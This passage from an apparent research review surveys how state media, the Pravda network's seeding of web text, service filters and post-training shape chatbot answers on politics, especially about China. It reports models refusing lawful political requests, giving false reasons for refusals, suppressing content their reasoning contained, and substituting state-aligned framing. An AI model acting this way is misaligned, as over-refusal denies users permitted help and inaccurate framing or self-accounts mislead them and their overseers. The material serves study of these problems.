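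All these audits used models from 2023 and 2024. When the Nature paper came out, Waight and colleagues repeated the memorisation test and the language comparisons on the newest models. Their *Cross-Model Audit* page describes how they put 828 political questions to nine models in Chinese and English, had two judge models pick the more favourable answer in each pair, and combined the results into one ranking, much as chess ratings do. The gap between the languages remained, and newer models tended to be even more positive about China in Chinese. A Western model's lean is mostly visible when someone asks in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked as the most favourable in both languages, which fits the direct control that Chinese developers work under.

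### Beyond China

If state control of the media causes this lean, the lean should also appear for other countries without a free press. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, such as Turkmenistan, Vietnam and Iceland. They asked four models about 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language. The less free a country's press, the more favorably the models described its government in the national language compared with English. For the countries with the freest press, answers in the national language were about as favorable as those in English or slightly more critical.

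This part is correlational. Countries with an unfree press differ from Iceland in many ways, including how much their people write online and how politely they write about presidents. Waight and colleagues ruled out one simple explanation, that models write more favorably about governments in general in certain languages. The pattern held for questions about the country itself but not for questions about the United States or China. They don't regard any one of their six studies as decisive, but argue that state influence on training text best explains all six together. That seems right for the direction of the effect, though its size in any commercial model is unknown.

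For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) collected 118 million state media articles from two large public training sets. They count outlets such as the BBC as state media, but separate editorially independent outlets from those a government controls. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025.

State media of both kinds fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages over the same period, so controlled outlets grew only from roughly 0.14% of English pages to 0.18%. The recent jump came mainly from independent outlets blocking the programs that collect web pages. The "controlled" label also includes Voice of America, the American government's broadcaster, which was reclassified in 2025. With labels from 2022, the controlled share of state media pages rises from 33% to 82%.

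State media supply a larger share of web pages in languages with little text online, including 17.8% in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian. Controlled outlets provide more than half of the state media pages in Uyghur and Belarusian. In Chinese, state media supply only 0.2% of pages, well below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. Most of the gap is probably because Li and colleagues counted pages on state outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues also counted copies elsewhere.

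### Articles that a model looks up

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so an article can affect an answer even if the model wasn't trained on it. Li and colleagues tested this with 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, such as whether Crimea belongs to Russia or Ukraine. They gave four models relevant state media articles to read before answering. The answers moved towards the claims of the country whose media the model had read. The answers diverged most when the articles were in English and so presumably meant for foreigners.

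Reading state media also made the models' answers match Wikipedia less often in eight of 16 set-ups, and more often in two. Reading Wikipedia made them match it more often in seven of eight set-ups, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because Wikipedia was also the answer key. Giving a model articles from every country that claimed the territory made its answers more consistent across languages, but those answers matched Wikipedia least often.

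The experiment used old models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, and gave them only state media as sources. An ordinary web search would usually return other sources too. The experiment is closest to real use when one government's outlets dominate the results, as they might for searches in Turkmen.

### The Pravda network

Russia has no chatbot that competes worldwide, and the online journal Riddle argues that it can therefore influence the leading ones only through the text they learn from. The Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages, looks like an attempt to do this. The French government agency Viginum exposed the network in February 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024 and aims to influence chatbots' answers more than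 to sway readers directly.

Early tests suggested that the network was influencing chatbots' answers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reported that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, had found that 18% of chatbot answers about the war in Ukraine cited sources linked to the Russian state.

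A much larger study found less agreement with Kremlin propaganda. Greene and Shapiro (2026) describe it in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* and published it in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in December 2026. Their software generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports about Ukraine, put them to five leading models, and collected nearly 90,000 answers. On questions about the Kremlin's narratives, fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with those narratives, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. More than half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's view also cast doubt on it.

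Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues had already run a small test in April 2025, a month after NewsGuard's report. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots and found that only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025).

| Test | Questions | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | repeating a false claim | 33% |
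| ISD | neutral, biased and manipulative questions about the war | citing a source linked to the Russian state | 18% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts based on Kremlin claims | supporting a false claim | 5% |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions from propaganda and news | agreeing with a Kremlin narrative | under 10% |

The choice of questions explains much of the disagreement. NewsGuard started from 15 claims that it already knew the network was spreading. According to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, it put each claim in an "innocent", a "leading" and a "malign" style. In the ISD study, chatbots cited Russian sources for 11% of neutral questions and 24% of manipulative ones. Questions that are manipulative or based on claims the network is known to spread are useful for finding out whether a chatbot can fail, but they are a poor measure of how often it fails when people ask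 ordinary questions, such as what happened in Kharkiv.

Test results also depend on which answers the testers count. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard did not distinguish answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. In their own test, 34 answers cited a Pravda site, but only four used it to support a false claim. About a third of the others gave the site undue credibility by presenting it as one side of "conflicting reports".

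Those 34 citations came from very specific prompts, such as ones about particular biological laboratories in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues attribute them to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a search finds mostly unreliable ones. They distinguish this from "grooming", the deliberate seeding of the web to influence models, for which they find little evidence. But grooming can also create data voids. A network that invents a detailed story about an obscure laboratory creates a void and fills it, because no newspaper will have written about something that didn't happen.

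Chatbots may also have improved. In *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, Huo (2026) reports on a test that NewsGuard itself ran with the American broadcaster NPR, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, but the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

Low rates of repetition don't rule out a subtler slant. *Propaganda Signals in LLMs* (2026) examines how models write about the war, including their choice of place names and their emotional language. It reports that each model has its own stable leanings, which tests of factual accuracy miss. A model could pass every question in Greene and Shapiro's test and still slightly favor Russia or Ukraine in its wording.

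These tests mostly show what chatbots find when they search, which developers can fix by blocking a website. Text that a model has already learned from is harder to correct. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), counted about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab says these pages will "almost certainly" skew future models, which is too confident, because one monthly release of Common Crawl has about two billion pages and developers filter them before training.

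DFRLab's own tests had mixed results. When DFRLab gave a version of Llama 3.1 the opening sentence of an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model reproduced the article almost word for word. It could not do the same for articles from Reliable Russian News, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. Common Crawl saved empty pages from some pro-Chinese sites because those sites load their text with a script that it doesn't run. DFRLab could not test most Pravda articles because they are too recent for this version of Llama to have seen.

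Greene and Shapiro's low figures are consistent with the lean that Waight and colleagues measured. Greene and Shapiro counted answers that agreed with particular narratives, while Waight and colleagues asked which of two answers was more favorable to a government, and an answer can be more favorable without repeating a false claim. The conditions also differ. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, repeats its key phrases, and writes in a language that has little other text and is used mainly in one country. The Pravda network produces a lot of repetitive text in English, but it competes with every newspaper that covers Ukraine, whereas the government of Turkmenistan has much less competition in Turkmen.

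### Is unintended influence manipulation?

Waight and colleagues believe that the influence they found has so far been indirect and unintentional. Chinese officials wrote their scripts for newspaper readers. If manipulation requires an intention to steer the person who ends up misled, nobody is manipulating a student in Toronto who asks ChatGPT in Chinese about the Communist Party. But the officials did mean to steer their readers, and a reader of the People's Daily knows whose paper it is. The student gets the officials' message with less sign of where it came from, which Waight and colleagues call laundering.

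In a smaller study of vaccine schedules in more than 59 countries, Waight and colleagues found strong signs that public health agencies also influence models' answers in this way. A ministry that publishes its schedule clearly and often will shape what a chatbot tells parents, as it should. So influence through training text can be large and go unnoticed by users without being manipulation. Whether it is manipulation depends more on what the text says and whether the government has silenced anyone who would contradict it.

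The Pravda network, by contrast, apparently does intend to influence chatbots, which makes it an attempt at manipulation, but it mostly fails. The Chinese press has produced a measurable slant without trying to, so it is the greater concern for anyone who judges by effect rather than intent.

Since the Nature paper, developers can hardly claim not to know about the lean in their models' Chinese answers, and on Klenk's view those who don't care about it come close to manipulation. But it isn't obvious what a careful company should do. Translating every question into English would hide the gap between languages and replace one set of leanings with another. Ahmed and colleagues recommend removing censored content from the training text, which is feasible in Chinese. In Uyghur, however, removing all state media would eliminate more than a sixth of the web pages a model could learn from, and the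 model would probably write worse Uyghur.

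## How information is withheld: refusals, blocked answers and omissions

A model can have learned a fact and still not pass it on. In a chat service, the user's question goes to the company's server, the service may search the web, the model writes an answer piece by piece, and the page displays it. The company can stop the information at any of these points, and a user who gets nothing often can't tell which. A filter on one website affects only that website's users, while a refusal trained into a model also affects people who use the model elsewhere.

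### Where a chat service stops a question

In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues located these points in five Chinese services in March 2025. They worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to compile 80 potentially sensitive questions, then asked every service each question five times, in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. They then compared what the server sent with what the page showed.

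A filter may check the question first. If it finds something forbidden, the service neither searches nor answers. When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question at this stage once, it did so in all five tries. In both Chinese scripts, all four blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and a question about the meaning of "May 35th", a way of writing 4 June without naming the date. One would expect this regularity from the keyword libraries that the Chinese standards call for.

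If the question passes, the service may search the web, and it can stop at this stage too. Baidu's chatbot sometimes announced what it would search for and then stopped. Kimi often fetched a list of pages, removed it and showed an error before the model wrote anything. Some of the most common sites in these searches, including Wikipedia and the New York Times, are inaccessible in mainland China. DeepSeek blocked the reply in 28 of the 33 cases where its search returned a Wikipedia page. The page itself may not have caused the blocking, since DeepSeek rarely searched and may have done so mainly for the more sensitive questions.

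The model itself may also refuse to answer because of its post-training, as DeepSeek did when asked what happened during the Great Leap Forward. Questions that led to such refusals did so in only about three of five tries on average. A model's output is partly random, so post-training can make a refusal likely but not certain. Ablove and colleagues argue that this is why companies under strict legal duties add filters outside the model.

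The last filter scans the answer while the model is writing it. When asked "Who is the leader of China?", Qwen wrote two bland sentences naming Xi Jinping, which the page then replaced with a warning about "inappropriate content". Baidu's server sent whole answers, but the page displayed only a word or two of them. Only about 8% of the questions that triggered a block at this stage did so in all five tries, presumably because the model words its answer differently each time.

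The table shows the share of the 80 questions that each service blocked at least once. It leaves out refusals that the model wrote itself.

| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese | Where it blocked most often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 74% | 76% | 83% | the answer |
| Kimi | 46% | 49% | 51% | the answer |
| DeepSeek | 35% | 38% | 38% | the answer |
| Qwen | 20% | 30% | 28% | the question |
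| Doubao | 4% | 6% | 8% | the question |

All five companies work under the same law, so the law alone can't explain a range from 4% to 83%. Doubao's low figure doesn't show that its users learn more, because a company whose model reliably gives safe answers has less need to block them. Ablove and colleagues did not systematically measure what the unblocked answers contained.

Some of these blocks are easier for users to notice than others. Someone who watches an answer vanish knows that the service had one. But when DeepSeek blocked a question, it showed no warning, and the result looked just like a refusal by the model. When Pan and Xu tried the services by hand, they found that Baidu's Ernie Bot responded to certain questions by suggesting a change of topic and even erasing the earlier conversation from the user's history.

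These filters also affect people outside China. Ablove and colleagues repeated their tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan and found the same pattern. They did not test from mainland China, where the blocking may be stricter. Ball and Hackemann worry that developers will apply one country's rules to everybody, which is largely what these services do, at least on their own websites.

### Do Chinese models refuse more?

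Developers who build products on a model reach it through a programming interface, which may lack some of the website's filters. Pan and Xu tested nine models through such interfaces and asked most of them each question 100 times. They drew their 145 questions about Chinese politics from Human Rights Watch reports, events that censors had removed from social media, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually.

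When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Pan and Xu tested DeepSeek and GPT-4o in 2025 and the other seven models in 2023, so the rates are a poor guide to what a current model would do.

The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded the refusals. The two groups wrote answers of similar length on less sensitive questions, which suggests that the difference isn't just because the Chinese models are generally terse.

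The accuracy results are more mixed. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers missed the key facts completely, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM were at about 8%, no worse than the American models. Some of the wrong answers avoided the subject. One model answered a question about internet censorship with the claim that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" and left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Another identified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. Pan and Xu count such errors as a sign of censorship because false answers make the truth harder to find, but they acknowledge that a model may also generate false details about a person because its training data contains little about them.

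Pan and Xu tested whether something other than censorship could explain the refusals, such as Chinese developers having weaker technology or different customers, or their models being more cautious in general. They used 30 of their questions on subjects that people in China can discuss or that the government itself publicises, such as regulations and top leaders. The Chinese models refused these much less often, and the gap with American models shrank. General caution or poor engineering would have affected these questions too.

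The 30 questions are less useful for ruling out gaps in the training text. Censors have removed the sensitive subjects from the Chinese web and left the others, so a model that learned from that web would know less about the subjects in the main test. Pan and Xu also counted short replies such as "I do not know" as refusals, so a model that lacked the information could be counted as refusing. Asking in English gave them better evidence. All the models tested in both languages refused more in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. A shortage of uncensored Chinese text is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the Chinese models' refusals.

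Refusals can also extend to harmless subjects. DeepSeek would not give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao Zedong.

### The same request, set in China and elsewhere

Chinese and American models differ in many ways, so comparing them always leaves some doubt about what causes any difference in their answers. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this problem by comparing each model with itself. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and set each one in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the names of the cities and the government. The requests either supported or opposed the government, and asked for help with either stating an opinion or organising people.

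They sent these requests in English to four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and four American ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash). The table shows the share each group refused.

| Request | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Set in an invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |
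| Stating an opinion, all places | 32.6% | 0.5% |
| Organising people, all places | 59.7% | 15.0% |

Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan when a user wanted to petition a Canadian city, but declined an otherwise identical request about Chinese cities and pointed to official channels. Neither the difficulty of the request nor Kimi's general caution can explain the difference.

The effect of organising is more surprising because it appears even when requests support the government. The Chinese models refused 24% of requests to state a pro-government opinion but 54% of requests to organise people in support of the government. For anti-government requests, the figures were 42% and 66%. A crowd that gathers in support of the government can still become a problem for it. The political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found a similar pattern on Chinese social media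 in 2013, when censors left up a good deal of harsh criticism and concentrated on posts that could bring people together.

The resemblance is only partial, because the models also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. They could tell criticism from organising. When Liu and colleagues asked them only to classify the requests, three of the four correctly labelled 95% of this criticism as not organising anyone. Doubao sometimes refused even to classify requests about organising in China.

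Liu and colleagues offer a plausible reason for this breadth. A government can learn about corrupt officials and public anger from criticism it tolerates, but a company gains nothing from letting criticism through and may be penalized for it, so refusing too much is safer for the company. The experiment can't show whether this is the cause, or whether the effects of safety training on other subjects have spread to politics.

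The same Chinese models refused outright less often in Chinese, and the gap between requests about China and requests about foreign countries fell from 62 percentage points to about 20. But they deflected in 23% of their political answers, compared with 2% in English, for instance by sending the user to official channels without helping. Counting only refusals therefore misses much of the help that Chinese-speaking users don't get. Deflection explains only part of the smaller gap, though, so the English figures probably exaggerate how differently these models treat China and other countries when people use them in Chinese.

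Liu and colleagues found much weaker support for the broader claim that Chinese models are especially strict about politics. They compared refusals of harmful political requests, such as help with a coup, with refusals of other harmful requests. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18 points larger for political requests, but randomly assigning the models to countries would produce a difference that large about a quarter of the time. The 18-point difference disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

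Refusing to provide a fact also differs from refusing to provide a service. A person who can't find out what happened in 1989 lacks information, but a person who can't get help with a petition can still write it alone. The requests in this experiment therefore test limits on expression more than limits on access to information.

### Western models and foreign governments

The American models in that experiment also refused more often when requests were about China. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for several countries. The Board rules on disputes over Facebook and Instagram posts, and Meta funds it through an independent trust. In March 2026, the Board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI by asking them in English for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in ten places.

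Five of the places enforce laws against criticising the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, have no such laws or don't enforce them. The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The average hides large differences between models, including two from the same company:

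| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The models often gave reasons, and some were false. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, saying that it could not criticise him "or any other political leader". But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, although the requests came from Australia, where that law doesn't apply. The Oversight Board warns that a model's account of its own behaviour is not reliable evidence of what caused it.

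The Board says that it can't determine the cause from the answers. The pattern could come from the training text, alignment, deliberate restrictions or some mixture. The two Gemini models presumably learned from much of the same web text, yet one refused nothing and the other refused 30% of requests about restrictive places. The difference is more likely to come from later training than from the text.

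Refusals that result from later training don't necessarily reflect deference to foreign governments. A flyer insulting the king of Thailand could put a Thai user in prison, and a model trained to avoid harm might refuse the request for that reason. It probably had no information showing that this user was in Australia. When models advised against protesting, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk for restrictive places, compared with 12% for permissive ones. The models also refused 41% of questions asking for an opinion about a government, whether the government was restrictive or permissive.

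Taiwan fits neither explanation well. It has strong protections for speech, but its refusal rate was the fifth highest of the ten, mainly because of the two Claude models. Perhaps those models treat anything close to the dispute with Beijing as sensitive. Nothing in the test shows that any government asked for these refusals. Still, it is odd that a protester in Brisbane can get more help from some American models against the Australian government's allies than against the government of Saudi Arabia.

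### Language and place

Whether a user gets an answer can also depend on the language of the question and the country it is sent from. For *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (2026), Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues collected more than 700,000 replies from 15 models to provocative statements and questions in 13 languages. They reached the online models through connections in 12 countries. They counted outright refusals together with "soft moderation", which includes evasive, incomplete and false replies.

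Most of what they counted has little to do with political control. The combined rate was 70% for generally harmful content, such as a question about building a bomb, but 17% for politics and 13% for religion. Their soft category includes replies that disagree with a bigoted statement, such as one that rejected the claim that gay people are a burden on society. The totals are therefore a poor measure of censorship, though they can show differences between languages.

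The rate was highest in Zulu (34%) and lowest in Portuguese (22%). German had the most outright refusals. Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that models were trained on little Zulu text and so respond more cautiously in it. If this speculation is right, Zulu speakers are missing answers that nobody decided to withhold from them.

The evidence that location matters is weaker. Russia had the highest rate, 33% against an average of 30%, but only DeepSeek, Claude and Grok were available there. GPT-4.1, which had the lowest rate of any model, was unavailable, so the mix of models could account for the gap. Comparing one model across countries avoids this problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash restricted more than 50% of its replies to German political statements when the connection was in India, about 35% in Germany and about 29% in Brazil. Lipphardt and colleagues drew some of the statements at random, which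 may explain part of that difference.

The results on China agree with the other studies. DeepSeek's online model restricted 47% of its replies to statements about China, compared with 20% for the other online models. On Chinese religion, DeepSeek restricted 41% of replies online but about 24% when the researchers ran the published model on their own machines. This suggests that the company's service adds restrictions to those already in the model. Lipphardt and colleagues contradict themselves on whether this holds across all subjects.

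### Answers with something missing

Omissions are harder to count than refusals because someone has to decide what the answer should have contained. Noels and colleagues, who call refusals "hard" censorship and omissions "soft", based that decision on what most models mentioned. They asked 14 models in up to six languages to "tell me about" 2,371 political figures, then used a judge model to identify which crimes, human rights abuses or good works each answer mentioned. If at least 80% of the models mentioned something, they counted its omission by another model as soft censorship.

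Only 3.3% of about 156,000 replies were refusals, and these often concerned people from the developer's own country. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often about people born in Russia, and DeepSeek and Qwen about people born in China. With its safety filters on, Google's Gemini refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. When Russian users asked YandexGPT about Hunter Biden, it replied that the internet has many sites on the topic and linked to a search page.

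Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but had a high rate of omissions about them. One would expect this from a developer that has to keep refusals low and still avoid criticism, as the Chinese test thresholds encourage. But the evidence is thin. The models agreed on a crime for only nine of the 57 Chinese-born figures, so a few answers could change the result. The omissions may also partly reflect Wenxiaoyan's short answers, since a short biography leaves out more of everything. YandexGPT and Claude, the other models with high omission rates, also wrote short answers.

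Using agreement between models as the standard also causes problems. Most of the 14 models are Western, so a Chinese or Russian model that simply describes a politician differently will seem to omit information. And if every model leaves out the same fact, the method can't detect the omission.

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so researchers can look for omissions without comparing it to other models. If the reasoning discusses a subject that the answer leaves out, the omission can't be due to ignorance. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* reports a comparison of R1's reasoning and answers from early 2025, covering 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China. The researchers asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each topic and checked whether the topic's words appeared in the reasoning and in the answer.

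DeepSeek blocked only 12 topics outright, with an error message or an empty reply. For another 72, about 11%, the reasoning contained words from the topic but the answer contained none of them. These cases were most common for the legal system, politics and history, with none found for technology or the environment. Many of the prompts involved criticism of the government or calls for collective action, the same kind of content that Liu and colleagues found models least likely to help with.

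Matching words is a crude test for omissions. An answer that discusses a protest as "this incident" could count as an omission, while one that names the protest and denies that it happened would pass. None of the 20 harmless comparison topics produced an omission, which is reassuring, but the sample is small. Even if R1 dropped the subject 11% of the time regardless of topic, there would be about a one in ten chance of seeing no omissions across 20 topics.

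To find out what was missing from R1's answers, the researchers gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's answer as the one R1 should have given. R1's answers were more likely than V3's to lack words such as "transparency", "objective" and "data". Some of this may be suppression, but a word like "objective" could also be missing because the two models phrase things differently. People could better separate the two explanations by checking a list of specific facts against both R1's reasoning and its answers.

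## How answers are distorted: false facts, substituted descriptions and one-sided framing

When a model leaves out a fact, a reader who knows the subject may notice the gap. Distortion fills that gap with something else. Its forms are easiest to tell apart by comparing accounts of the same event. On 13 October 2022, a few days before the Chinese Communist Party's 20th congress, Peng Lifa hung banners demanding political change from Sitong Bridge, an overpass in Beijing, and sent up smoke to attract attention. The first row of the table is an accurate sentence about this protest, and the other rows are invented examples of distorted answers.

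| Form | What an answer might say |
|---|---|
| None (accurate) | A lone protester hung banners demanding political change and sent up smoke to draw attention. |
| Fabrication | A lorry caught fire on the bridge and held up the morning traffic. |
| Substitution | Banners decorated the bridge as the city prepared for the Party congress. |
| Endorsement | The authorities lawfully removed illegal propaganda that threatened social stability. |
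| Deflection | Police in London and Paris also arrest people who block roads and bridges. |
| Uneven scrutiny | Foreign media allege, without confirmation, that a man protested. Officials explained that traffic soon returned to normal. |

The lorry story is the easiest to disprove, since one photograph of the banners would be enough. The distortion in the other versions is harder to show. Banners did hang from the bridge and the city was preparing for a congress, so the substituted version is false only in how it connects them. The sentence about London and Paris may be entirely true, but it doesn't answer the question. Each caveat in the last row might be reasonable on its own, and the slant is visible only by comparison with the officials' statement, which has no caveat.

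Real answers mix these forms, sometimes with a refusal. Yang and colleagues showed a photograph of the bridge to Qwen3-VL-8B, an image-reading model from Alibaba, and asked in Chinese what was in it. The model declined to answer, but it also called the banner "illegal political propaganda" and said that people should report such material to the authorities. The user would learn the official view of Peng's demands without learning what they were.

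Another Alibaba model, Qwen3.5-9B, received a picture of a march in memory of Tibetans who had burned themselves to death in protest. It described the placards, the names of the dead and the white scarves in about 900 Chinese characters, and a user who checked this description against the picture would find no errors. It then blamed the deaths on the "Dalai clique" and called the march foreign-backed separatist propaganda.

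### Scoring refusal and framing separately

Many audits look for refusals, and by that measure a model that stops refusing has improved. Yang and colleagues therefore scored refusal separately from state-aligned framing, which advances a government's official account against the documented record. An answer counted as state-aligned only if it used a recognisable technique and leaned consistently towards the official account. Calling a detention camp a place of "vocational training" counted, for example. Random mistakes didn't, and neither did saying that a dissident was "convicted of inciting subversion", which neutrally reports a court's decision.

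The researchers tested nine models, all small enough to run on a good home computer. Seven came from Chinese developers, one was Pixtral, from the French company Mistral, and one was Meta's Llama 3.2. The main test used 200 photographs of subjects such as Xinjiang, Taiwan and the 2019 Hong Kong protests. Each model described every photograph three times in Chinese and three times in English. For 52 subjects, the researchers also compared answers about a photograph with answers to a plain request, such as "Please tell me about" followed by the subject's name. A last test used altered pictures, some reduced to a silhouette. Claude Opus 4.7 scored all 21,708 answers from these tests, and GPT-5.5 scored them again as a check. The figures below are based on Claude's scores unless stated otherwise.

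| Models and language of the question | State-aligned framing | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| All nine, Chinese | 16.0% | 3.4% |
| All nine, English | 5.9% | 4.9% |
| Chinese developers, Chinese | 18.7% | 4.1% |
| Chinese developers, English | 7.1% | 5.2% |
| Other developers, Chinese | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| Other developers, English | 1.6% | 3.6% |

The effect of language is the firmest result. Both judges found that all nine models used more state-aligned framing in Chinese than in English. Refusals were slightly less common in Chinese, so an audit that counted only refusals would have suggested that Chinese speakers get marginally more open answers. The framing result is consistent with the lean that Waight and colleagues measured in text models, and its cause is just as uncertain.

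The effect of the developer's country is less certain. When Claude labelled the answers, it found state-aligned framing in 12.9% of those from the Chinese models and 4.0% of those from the two Western models, a ratio of 3.2. The ratio was 1.6 when GPT-5.5 labelled them, and the same when three human experts labelled a sample of 200. The comparison group of two models is also very small. There are only 36 ways to pick two models out of nine, so even if the Western models had ranked at the extreme end, the probability of a result that extreme by chance would have been one in 18 in a standard two-sided test, which misses the usual threshold of one in 20. The direction is probably right, given everything else known about Chinese models, but the 3.2 is not reliable on its own.

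### Does the subject matter?

Yang and colleagues had coders mark 155 of the photographs as highly sensitive because their subjects had a record of censorship or suppression. The other 45 were related to politics but acceptable to the authorities, such as the standard portrait of Mao. The Chinese models used state-aligned framing for 18.4% of responses on the sensitive subjects, compared with 5.9% for the other models. On the acceptable subjects, the rates were 3.5% and 0.4%. The gap between the two groups of models was thus about 12 percentage points on sensitive subjects and about 3 on acceptable ones.

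They take this as evidence against the idea that the Chinese models merely learned from different text or are less capable, since such differences should affect harmless subjects too. The argument is stronger against lower capability than against different text, because official Chinese writing differs from other writing mostly on sensitive subjects. A model that had simply read a lot of it would also distort mainly those subjects, even without post-training. When GPT-5.5 did the scoring, the contrast was also only half as large and could have been due to chance.

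How the question introduced the subject made a larger difference. When the researchers named a person or event without showing a picture, 36.5% of the answers were state-aligned and about another quarter were refusals. When they showed a picture of the same subjects and asked for a description, 9.8% were state-aligned and 1.4% were refusals. One explanation is that a picture leads a model to keep to what is visible. A more mundane one is that these small models often didn't recognise the subject, identifying only a man at a lectern, for example, and so had no facts about it to distort.

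Distortion seems to depend partly on whether a model recognizes the subject. A black outline of a photograph of the 1989 hunger strike in Beijing still produced state-aligned framing in nine of 54 answers, while outlines of a cat and a child produced none. The wording of the question also had an effect. When the researchers asked "What is happening in this image?" instead of asking for a description, the rate for the 200 photographs rose from 8.8% to 11.4%. People who look something up are more likely to ask what is happening, or to ask about it by name, than to ask for a description of a photograph. The overall rate of 10.9% may therefore understate how often these models distort answers to ordinary questions about the same subjects.

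### Which forms are most common?

Claude marked 2,369 answers as state-aligned. Of these, 75% used substitution, 52% endorsed the official position and 15% deflected. Some answers did more than one of these, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Asking in Chinese changed how often models distorted their answers, but the mix of methods was nearly the same in both languages.

A substitution can be as small as one phrase. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, describing the 2024 inauguration of Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, got the dark suit, the purple tie and the flowers right, but called the national flag beside the lectern "a flag of Taiwan Province". Yang and colleagues list this phrase as substitution in one place and as endorsement in another. It fits both categories, so the shares are approximate.

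Their categories also differ slightly from those in the Sitong Bridge table. Inventing a harmless scene or casting doubt on a documented fact counts as substitution, and false balance counts as deflection. A separate factual check covers fabrication. Among the state-aligned answers that failed this check, 57% stated something false or mislabelled something. Among the other answers that failed, 13% did so, and most of the rest only left things out. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because relabelling a camp counts as both a factual failure and state-aligned framing. The gap still supports treating omission and distortion as different problems.

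### Four generations of Qwen

Four of the nine models are successive versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so Yang and colleagues could look for changes over time. Each version gave 2,412 answers.

| Model | Release | State-aligned framing | Refusal | Median length of an answer, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | August 2024 | 4.8% | 9.0% | 203 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | January 2025 | 7.2% | 5.4% | 328 |
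| Qwen3-VL-8B | September 2025 | 21.4% | 2.0% | 893 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | November 2025 | 33.0% | 4.6% | 806 |

The distortion also became more open. Among state-aligned answers, the share endorsing the official position rose from 47% in the oldest version to 75% in the newest, while the share using substitution fell from 74% to 66%.

Yang and colleagues describe this as censorship migrating from refusal to reframing, but that shift can explain only part of the change. Between the oldest and newest versions, refusals fell by 4.4 percentage points and state-aligned framing rose by 28.2. Even if every lost refusal had become a state-aligned answer, that would account for less than a sixth of the rise. The rest came from questions that the oldest version had answered without such framing.

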